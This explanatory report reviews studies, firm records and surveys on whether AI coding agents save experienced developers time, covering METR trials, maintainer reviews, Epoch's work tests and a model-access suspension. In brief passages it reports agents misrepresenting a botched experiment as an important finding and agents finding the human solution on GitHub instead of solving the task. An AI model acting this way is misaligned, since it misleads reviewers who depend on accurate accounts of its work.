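A program scores every task in METR's original suite, which favours agents because AI developers can train models directly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. The models of that time also tended to guess how to proceed when they should have looked something up. In one task, they guessed how an interface worked and read the accompanying documentation only after getting an error.

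The November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are closer to deciding what is worth building than to fixing a bug, and a developer's experience may remain useful for longer in such decisions. Some familiar coding tasks also depend partly on judgement, because automatic tests can show whether a fix works but not whether a maintainer would accept it.

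Horizons also seem to be much shorter on real work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. If the companies used the hours of employees who know the work, a ratio of 5 to 18 would explain much of the gap, and messier tasks or stricter standards could explain the rest. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself, and the work was research, not routine maintenance.

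### The same problem and the same time limit

A time horizon relates an agent's success rate on tasks to the time those tasks take a person. A more direct test is to give a person and an agent the same problem and the same amount of time, then compare their scores.

In 2024, METR compared agents working alone with humans on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering that later became part of its time-horizon suite. In one, participants must make a script for fine-tuning a language model run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In another, they must repair a model whose internal table of words has been scrambled. Each problem comes with a working but poor solution, and the score measures how far a participant improves on it.

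Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), who created RE-Bench, found that whether agents outscored human experts depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents, running on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from additional time.

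These people were experts in the field but did not know the solutions in advance. They spent part of the first two hours reading the code and deciding what to try, and many had achieved little by then. A developer who already knew what to do would skip much of that stage, so the agents' early lead may not carry over to familiar tasks. The experts' later lead may not carry over either, because a familiar bug fix is usually finished too quickly for anyone to benefit from eight hours of experimenting. The experts were also allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

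The models are two years old, and the eight-hour result no longer describes what agents can do. Each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours of human work in METR's suite, well below the time horizon of the best models of November 2026. But the 2024 experiment still shows why a claim that agents beat experts, or the reverse, means little without a time limit.

Programming contests provide a similar comparison with some of the best human competitors. In July 2025, an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo against 12 people who had qualified through a year of contests. Contestants had ten hours to write a program that guided robots across a grid in as few operations as possible. Such problems have no known perfect answer, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. The model came second. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer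 who had previously worked at OpenAI, won by about 10%.

Dębiak had not seen the problem before, but he had years of practice with methods that tend to work on such problems, such as making small random changes to a solution and mostly keeping the ones that improve it. This experience gave him a good idea of what to try, but he still had to run his ideas to find out which worked. He had no knowledge of a particular codebase to draw on. Contest scores depend only on the program's output, so nobody had to understand or maintain the model's code afterwards.

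An equivalent test for familiar work would time a maintainer and an agent on the same issue from the maintainer's own project. The four issues from METR's repository come closest here. They took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, and the agents used models from 2024.

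## Maintainers and employers judging agents' finished work

Most coding benchmarks test a change by running it and checking the result. Maintainers also read the change, because the project will have to maintain it, and they may reject code that works. In two studies, reviewers applied this standard to agents' finished changes, and one employer graded agents' work as it would grade its own staff's.

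### What tests check

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most popular coding benchmarks, contains 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. A developer had already fixed each issue, and the project had merged the fix. An agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix. A program then runs tests from the developer's pull request, which the agent has not seen, and counts the issue as resolved if the agent's change passes. People checked the issues beforehand to remove tests that would reject a valid solution.

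This kind of scoring is quick and cheap. METR later pointed out that the best models could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in early 2025, when its first trial found a slowdown. By August 2025 the best models scored 70% to 75%, but METR thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve three quarters of real issues.

Three tasks that METR gave to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet show what tests can and can't catch. One came from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. A user wanted it to support type aliases, which are new names for existing types (such as "Point" for a pair of numbers). The agent's instructions included a reply to this request that said where the fix should go, which similar feature to imitate and what to call the new test file. Even with the right approach spelled out, the agent missed a case that the human author had covered. Its fix worked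 for the user's example but ignored any special rule that a user had set up for an alias, and two of the hidden tests caught the mistake.

Another task, for the JavaScript library stdlib, was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting characters such as emoji. The agent's function passed the tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent wrote its own code for something an existing stdlib function already did, added redundant input checks, and left gaps in the tests and documentation.

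The remaining task involved a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the human's returned nothing. The tests didn't cover this difference, and the instructions didn't make clear which behaviour was right.

Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that code is in the right place, follows the project's style, is properly documented and doesn't duplicate existing code. Tests can catch damage to other parts of the project, but only in the parts they cover. A developer who knows the project has an advantage in all these respects. If she sees at once how to fix a bug, she often also knows where the fix belongs and which existing function to use.

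### Issues from METR's first trial

These three tasks come from a small study that METR published in August 2025. METR gave an agent 18 issues from its first trial, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent got a working copy of the project with everything installed. METR then ran the human author's tests on the agent's changes.

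The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded several other attempts in which the agent had found the human's solution on GitHub.

The 38% pass rate is a rough check on how to convert contractors' hours into maintainers' hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, measured in contractors' time. If contractors took 5.5 times as long as maintainers, they would need about seven hours for the average issue here, and a typical curve for an agent with a one-hour horizon predicts a success rate of about 16%. If they instead lost a fixed 75 minutes learning the code, the curve predicts about 31%. The measured rate is closer to the second prediction, which suggests that the contractors' relative disadvantage shrinks on longer tasks, though 18 issues are too few to be sure.

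METR's staff, who were not maintainers of either project, then read one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or wrong documentation | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
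| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every attempt had at least three of these five faults. Except for errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed, so a passing score did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work.

Better instructions might have prevented some of this. The agent's instructions did not mention documentation, and a maintainer could have asked for it in one sentence. METR thought project-specific instructions with good examples might help close the gap. But the agent was told to run any style checks the project had, and 11 of the 15 attempts still had formatting, style or type errors. Denicola also found in the trial that the improvement from a better prompt didn't last.

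A change is ready to merge only if it has none of these five faults. If an agent avoided each fault 90% of the time, and the faults were independent, only 59% of its changes would be ready to merge. If it avoided each fault 98% of the time, 90% would be ready. An agent can therefore improve a lot on every fault before a maintainer can accept most of its work without changes.

The study used a simple agent and a model from February 2025. Both projects also have strict standards, which a small company's internal tool may not need. Fifteen attempts are too few to show that agents of that time never produced mergeable code, but the study shows that an agent can score decently on tests even when all its work needs repair.

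### Maintainers' decisions on 296 pull requests

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out between mid-2024 and late 2025.

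The 95 issues in the sample were mostly small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August study, so these issues are closer to the sort of bug a maintainer might know how to fix as soon as she reads the report.

METR asked the maintainers to review the changes as they normally would, and did not tell them which ones came from agents. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, but METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This instruction favoured the agents, since too few tests had been the most common fault among attempts that passed in the August study.

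The main analysis counts every change that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. That seems fair, because maintainers also reviewed some failed changes from 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had failed a valid solution.

#### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Two good reviewers can disagree about the same change, so some refusals say more about the reviewer than about the code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years or months before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68:

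corrected merge rate = merge rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, the corrected rate is 50%, which means they accept the agent's changes half as often as they accepted the human fixes.

On average, merge rates were 35 percentage points below the test scores, or 24 points after the correction. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged its work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. They would therefore have rejected about 60% of the changes that passed, or a little over 40% after the correction. METR describes the corrected share as "roughly half".

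The correction assumes that inconsistent reviewers only err by rejecting good code, but a tired reviewer may also accept bad code. If maintainers mistakenly accepted one bad change in ten, the true share of good changes among those that passed would be about 50%, not 58%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. By a rough calculation, that uncertainty alone means the 24-point gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

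The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable. They rated the human fixes at 90% on average, so many of those refusals were probably over small matters. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, agents still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests. Objections to small details therefore do not explain the gap.

#### Why maintainers refused working code

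Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some changes passed the tests but had a bug or did not solve the issue. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. Maintainers refused many for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or departures from the project's conventions.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4 did hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the maintainers' standard, but more of its failures were due only to code quality, while the older model more often failed the tests. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

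The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the difference may reflect the projects' standards or only those of the individual reviewers.

It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is closing. Across all five models, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than merge rates, but that trend largely disappears without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released. In scikit-learn, the gap shrank. METR considers the evidence for a widening gap weak.

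#### One attempt and no feedback

METR warns against concluding that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their changes. The human fixes in the comparison were the final merged versions, so they already included any revisions. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems with quality and conventions.

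How much work it takes to correct an agent's code depends on the fault. If the agent has duplicated a function that the project already has, a maintainer who knows the function can name it in one sentence and let the agent try again. She then has to review the new version, but she already knows what to look for. If the agent misunderstood the bug, she has to explain more, and it may be quicker to write the fix herself.

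For a developer who wants to hand over a small fix without following up, though, the first attempt matters a lot. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these issues when judged by tests, but only 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Both estimates are uncertain because the issues don't vary much in length. If a fix takes eight minutes by hand and the agent's first attempt is acceptable half the time, then by the delegation inequality, delegating saves time only if instructing, waiting and reviewing take less than four minutes in total. Review alone took maintainers nearly that long in METR's experiment on its own repository.

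These figures describe agents up to late 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with agents from December 2026.

### Newer models and an employer's standard

Evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from companies' private code, such as calculating taxes correctly or moving customers to a new system. Agents can't have seen the code or its solutions on the internet, and they have to follow each company's own rules and conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest resolution rate, 38.8%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 90% on public issues from SWE-bench Verified in the XYEval experiment.

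Ten tasks are too few to show how agents do on private code in general, and these ten may be harder than the public ones. Still, the low score makes it risky to assume that newer models can handle unfamiliar conventions just because they nearly always pass the tests on well-known projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

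Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, published in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task, without human help.

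Only the interactive data tool tasks are clearly software development, although others may also involve some code. The test therefore mainly measures research and communication, and its overall score doesn't measure how well agents fix bugs.

Epoch scored the output against lists of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models did 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if an employee had submitted the same work, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

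Some of the failures were matters of taste. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's house style, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one. GPT-6 Astra had a more worrying failure in a small experiment it ran on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An error like this takes a lot of work for a reviewer to catch, because the report looks complete and the mistake is in the experiment's setup.

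Models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. This is weak evidence that agents do well on familiar programming tasks, at least when the developer can explain what she knows.

Epoch's results also exclude a basic chart-making task, which the researchers removed because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now automates part of that work. Including it as a twelfth task with full marks would have raised the average only from 65% to about 68%. But going from no tasks an agent can take over to one matters much more to an employer than three points on the average. A developer can also benefit from an agent that does one routine job reliably, even if it fails at most others.

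### From a reviewer's verdict to time saved

All of these tests measure the quality of an agent's unaided work by an expert's standard, not how much time the expert would save by starting from that work. The August 2025 study does allow a rough estimate of the time saved. METR estimated that making one of the agent's attempts mergeable would take a person 42 minutes on average, while the maintainers had needed 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, to do the tasks by hand. If those figures are right, a maintainer who repaired the agent's attempt would save time as long as instructing the agent, waiting for it and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes.

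METR estimated that attempts that had passed the tests needed only 26 minutes of repair. But those tests came with the human solution, so a maintainer dealing with a new issue wouldn't have them to pick out the good attempts.

The 36-minute margin is hard to reconcile with the trial these issues came from, in which developers using much the same models took longer than those working without AI. The repair estimates may be too low. METR calls them very rough, and the people who made them could compare the agent's work with the finished human version, which a maintainer would not have. A single repair estimate also leaves out the repeated prompting and checking that developers did in the trial.

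In the March 2026 study, maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. The published analysis covers whether they would merge the changes, not these times. METR suggests a future study could compare how long agents and humans take to produce a finished change.

Whether a maintainer would accept an agent's work is a poor measure of whether the agent saved her time. The agent's function for cutting up text had four of the five faults, so METR would not have merged it. But METR thought the function would take only 15 minutes to fix, and every issue in that study had taken a maintainer at least 20 minutes by hand. If the instruction was short and the review quick, the agent might still have saved her a little time. A one-line fix that she accepts may save her none, if she could have typed it in the time it took to read.

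## Company records, code repositories and developers' reports

METR's trials timed the developers who wrote the code but not the colleagues who reviewed it. Company records and public repositories cover the work of both groups, across thousands of people doing their normal jobs. Surveys and observation show what developers hand over to agents and how they check the results. None of these sources includes the same familiar task done both by hand and with an agent, so they can't directly measure how much time an agent saves on such a task. But they can show whether time saved on individual tasks leads to more finished work.

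### Comparing changes between groups

Most studies of these records use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome in a group that started using agents with the change over the same period in a group that did not. If finished tasks rose by 15% among the agent users and by 10% among the others, the estimated effect of agents is about 5 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents.

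*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) shows why the comparison group matters. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents came into use there. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but agents were probably not the cause, because reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. (Some of those 228 may have used AI in ways that left no trace, which would hide part of the effect.) The one large change specific to the repositories with agents was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Testing also improved a little, and developers put about as much effort into coding as before.

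### More code and longer reviews

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, meetings and tasks in the work-tracking program Jira, between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, and that these delays had little to do with a firm's growth. That seems plausible, although firms that reorganised their teams while buying agents would still distort the comparison.

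They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished Jira tasks | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

The 30% is an average over everyone in a firm, whether or not they used an agent. If half of the engineers used agents, and everyone had written the same amount of code before, the users would be writing about 60% more.

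A Jira task counted as finished once its code was in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks, well below the rise in code. Chen and Stratton tested whether tasks had become bigger, which could explain the gap, by using machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer. They found no change in the average. Firms could also have used the gain to shrink their teams. The number of engineers did not change significantly, but the estimates can't exclude a fall of up to 13.8%. A team that shrank by that much and still finished the same number of tasks would be finishing 16% more per engineer, so a moderate gain per person is possible.

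In November, a new version of the paper added data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises this version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The sample is now 655 firms, and the estimated effects of agents are 44% more lines of code, 36% more pull requests and 13.7% more finished tasks. The increase in finished tasks is borderline statistically significant, but it is higher than the August version's upper limit of 12%. The difference may be due to newer agents or to firms learning to use them better, but the set of firms also changed. If engineers worked the same hours, 13.7% more finished tasks would mean about 12% less time per task.

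#### Who does the reviewing

In both versions, reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. Woodruff reports that the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose 56%, and that comments per change rose 39%. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, adds that the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%, although the pull requests were no larger than before. The paper's abstract confirms that this share rose but doesn't give the figures.

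If reviewers ask for changes twice as often on pull requests of the same size, the code may be worse, or firms may have become stricter. In an interview with Chen and Stratton, one engineer described a company rule, introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages, that senior staff had to approve all AI-generated code. That rule would have slowed reviews even if the quality of the code had stayed the same.

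The extra reviewing falls mostly on people who are already familiar with the code. In the November data, they did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms picked reviewers at random. The delegation inequality assumes that the developer checks the agent's work herself, but in a company a colleague usually reviews it again. Suppose an agent saves a developer 20 minutes on a bug fix, but her colleague needs ten minutes longer than usual to review it, so the team saves ten minutes. If the colleague then sends the change back, and the second round takes each of them ten minutes, the team loses ten minutes overall, though a trial that timed only the developer would record a saving of ten minutes.

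The amount of additional review work is less clear. Woodruff reports that reviews took 58.5% longer once a reviewer had started. With 36% more pull requests, review labour would have more than doubled if reviewers had been working for all of that time. But Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43%, while coding labour fell by 23%. The longer review times therefore probably include a lot of time when the reviewer was doing something else.

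Review seems to have had some effect, since bug reports per developer did not change significantly. In Chen and Stratton's simulations up to 2031, software output rises by 58% if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Five-year projections are very uncertain, but these show how strongly the predicted benefit depends on people who know the code.

All the firms were Jellyfish customers, which is one reason for caution. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Less careful companies might review agents' code more quickly and find the problems later.

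Other data show a similar gap between code written and software delivered. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, matched AI users among more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar developers and followed both over time. The combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents was 180% more commits, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. According to Pipeline Mag, a version of the paper with more than 500,000 developers reports increases of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and the same 30% in releases. A 30% rise in releases would be a substantial benefit, but it does not show that developers finished familiar tasks faster, because they may have used agents to start projects they would never have attempted by hand.

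Figures from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, are less encouraging. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that automatic runs rose by 59%, while runs on the main branch, the version of the code a team releases from, fell by 7% for the median team. The 59% may not describe the median team, so a few very active teams could account for part of the gap between the two figures.

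In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as those written by people (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if people believe that human reviewers can't keep up. But the result on review capacity agrees with Chen and Stratton's records, which don't depend on opinion.

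### A stronger model, withdrawn and restored

Better models might reduce these problems. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used an interruption in access to Claude Fable 5 to test whether a stronger model gets more work merged. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access under export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model came out, and access returned on 1 July.

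Most of the developers affected by the suspension went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8. Claude Code, the agent they were using, can add a line to a pull request that names the model, and Hua used this line to identify who used which. Fable 5 was named on 82% of the 297 developers' pull requests before the suspension, under 1% during it and 27% afterwards.

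The government chose the dates, which makes this comparison much more convincing than one between people who like a new model and people who don't. Hua measured the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days and fitted this equation:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if a pull request was merged in time and 0 otherwise. α allows for differences between developers and γ for differences between days. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, from the first three days after it, and from the two weeks after access returned. The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

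That effect was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers didn't always use Fable 5 when they could. For pull requests where they did, Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Hua also compared the same developers' work in the week before and the week after they switched models, for five ordinary upgrades during 2026. Among 1,208 developers, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Weekly merged pull requests rose by 2.4% compared with developers who hadn't switched, but the interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise.

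#### Why the merge rate could hardly move

These results are less surprising than they look, because the developers who later used Fable 5 were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week before it came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Half of all merges happened within half an hour of the pull request being opened. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied with the result. The results don't contradict METR's study, in which maintainers would have refused many changes that passed the tests.

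The merge rate also doesn't measure how long a task took. If Opus 4.8 needed four rounds of correction to produce a fix and Fable 5 needed one, the developer would merge the fix either way. Hua found that the Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so they evidently didn't slow down much without the model. But the comparison group's numbers were falling because of how Hua had sampled it, so these counts don't give a reliable estimate of the model's effect.

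Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. There was no sign that they gave the new models harder work, since the length of descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features stayed about the same.

Suppose the 2.7 points were a rise in p, the probability in the delegation inequality that a result is usable. On a familiar task that takes 40 minutes by hand, this rise would save about one minute, and a rise of 8 points, the upper limit, would save about three. A stronger model would have to reduce the time spent instructing, waiting or reviewing to save much more, and we can't tell from Hua's data whether Fable 5 did.

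Another limit is that only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and the main suspension estimate uses about 7% of the developers' pull requests. When Hua repeated the analysis on all the developers' pull requests, the effect was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but Fable 5 had produced so few of them that a real effect would have been hard to detect. As in METR's pilot with two models, everyone had AI throughout, so the result doesn't show how developers would have performed without it.

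The paper also shows how selection effects can distort comparisons of models by merge rate. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged pull requests that named Opus 4.8 about 2.6 percentage points more often than those that named Fable 5, the newer model. Among pull requests from the same developer and repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that most of the original gap came from differences between the people who chose each model.

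### Do experienced developers get more out of agents?

Company averages and merge rates can hide large differences between developers. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* comes closest to comparing people by how well they know a codebase. It covers 9,427 pull requests that four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, helped produce on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. For each of the 1,701 developers, the researchers calculated the share of the project's closed pull requests that person had written or reviewed. They counted roughly the top fifth (390 people) as core developers and the rest as peripheral. Everyone had contributed before 2025, so nobody could become a core developer just by submitting large amounts of agents' work.

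Core and peripheral developers used agents about equally often, although some peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else. Peripheral developers used agents evenly across bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests, while core developers focused their use on documentation and tests.

This is consistent with core developers finding it quicker to fix bugs themselves. A maintainer often knows the fix as soon as she reads the bug report, but she can't type 50 tests much faster than anyone else. Other possible reasons are that many developers dislike writing documentation and that mistakes in documentation do less harm than mistakes in the program. The study has no data on what core developers did by hand, so it can't show that they kept the familiar bug fixes for themselves.

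Projects frequently merged core developers' agent-assisted work into the main branch. Across core developers and newcomers, an average of 74% of the agents' pull requests needed no changes from a developer before acceptance. Core developers took part in review discussions only slightly more than newcomers did, so the two groups did not differ sharply in how they handled the agents' work.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* cites earlier reports by McKinsey and Jellyfish in which experienced developers benefited more from AI than junior developers, who in some cases took 7% to 10% longer with it. It also cites a study that found no significant difference. These results mostly concern chat tools and autocomplete, but the reason for the experts' advantage may well apply to agents too. A junior developer who can't tell whether a suggestion is right may follow it for an hour before finding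 out, and an agent can produce much more wrong code in that hour than autocomplete could.

Experience with AI tools may also help. In a survey METR ran in early 2026, people who had used AI tools for longer reported that AI added more value to their work. These are self-reports, and people who got little out of the tools may have stopped using them, leaving mostly satisfied users in the long-experience group.

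There is a reasonable case that experts use agents better than other people do, but it doesn't follow that agents save them more time. Suppose a newcomer needs 120 minutes for a bug fix by hand and 50 with an agent, while a maintainer needs 20 minutes by hand and 16 with an agent. The maintainer finishes in about a third of the newcomer's time when both use agents, so she is better at using one. But the agent saves her only 4 minutes (20%), while it saves the newcomer 70 minutes (58%). Records of agents' work contain only the times with an agent. Working out who gained more also requires the times by hand, which repositories don't store.

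Experts may still gain more than newcomers on large jobs. If a maintainer can split a week of work into parts that agents complete reliably, and a newcomer can't, her knowledge could save her days. The tenure results in Cui and colleagues' trials don't show whether this is true, because those developers had only autocomplete.

### What experienced developers hand over

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers between August and October 2025. The developers had 3 to 25 years of professional experience, and each was observed for 45 minutes on a task they chose, then interviewed. The researchers also surveyed 99 developers with an average of nearly 13 years in the profession. The main finding was that these developers did not "vibe code", which here means trusting an agent's code without carefully reading it.

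The developers kept control of the design in particular. Of the 13 people observed, 11 were building something new, and all 11 controlled the plan. Eight wrote it themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written. Developers also gave very specific instructions. One survey respondent supplied file names, variables and error messages to keep the agent's changes small. Another participant wrote a long, detailed prompt but told the agent to carry out only the first step.

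Participants checked the agent's code more closely when they knew the subject. The nine who worked within their own expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three people on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead the implementation. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did. Two of the three refused the agent's requests to install additional software. The remaining participant, whose task was also unfamiliar, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

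Thirteen people is a very small sample, and the paper is not quite consistent about which of them were experts in their task, since it elsewhere lists one of the nine as an outsider. Still, the pattern suggests that familiarity with the code can lengthen review, an effect that is easy to miss in the delegation formula. A developer who knows the code can review each line faster than a newcomer, but she may also read many more lines. If a newcomer spends five minutes trying out the program and a maintainer spends eight reading the change, the maintainer will probably find more of the errors.

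When the nine developers wanted something corrected, five asked the agent to do it and four edited the code by hand. One who asked the agent wanted to keep everything in its conversation record, while one who edited by hand thought this would avoid having to explain everything again later. Both could be right, depending on how much more work they wanted from the agent in the same session.

In the survey, respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. They still rated agents as suitable for their most recent task, at 4.7 out of 6 on average, and their enjoyment compared with working without agents at 5.1 out of 6. They found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described work and unsuitable for complex work. Familiar tasks that a developer can explain in a few sentences fit the first category. The researchers didn't time anyone doing the same work by hand, so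 these ratings don't show whether agents were faster.

The survey also drew on a group favourable to AI. Huang and colleagues deliberately invited people who had contributed to AI projects on GitHub or shown an interest in them, so the survey probably missed developers who had tried an agent and given up. Of those invited, 6% replied, including one with 20 years of experience who said "there is no way I'll EVER go back to coding by hand".

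Engineers at Anthropic described a similar division of work in late 2025. According to O'Reilly, the 132 who answered a company survey reported that they used Claude in 60% of their daily work and that it had raised their productivity by 50%. But Hua, citing the same survey, notes that more than half could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. They mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where a mistake would do little harm. They work for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason to treat the 50% with caution. The limited hand-offs are perhaps more credible, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate how much work its engineers could hand over.

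### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of whom were software engineers. Most of the others were researchers, academics, founders or managers. Respondents had programmed for 12 years on average but had used agents for only seven months. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

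The gap fits METR's point in *Task Substitution and Uplift* that people with agents take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For the survey, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project.

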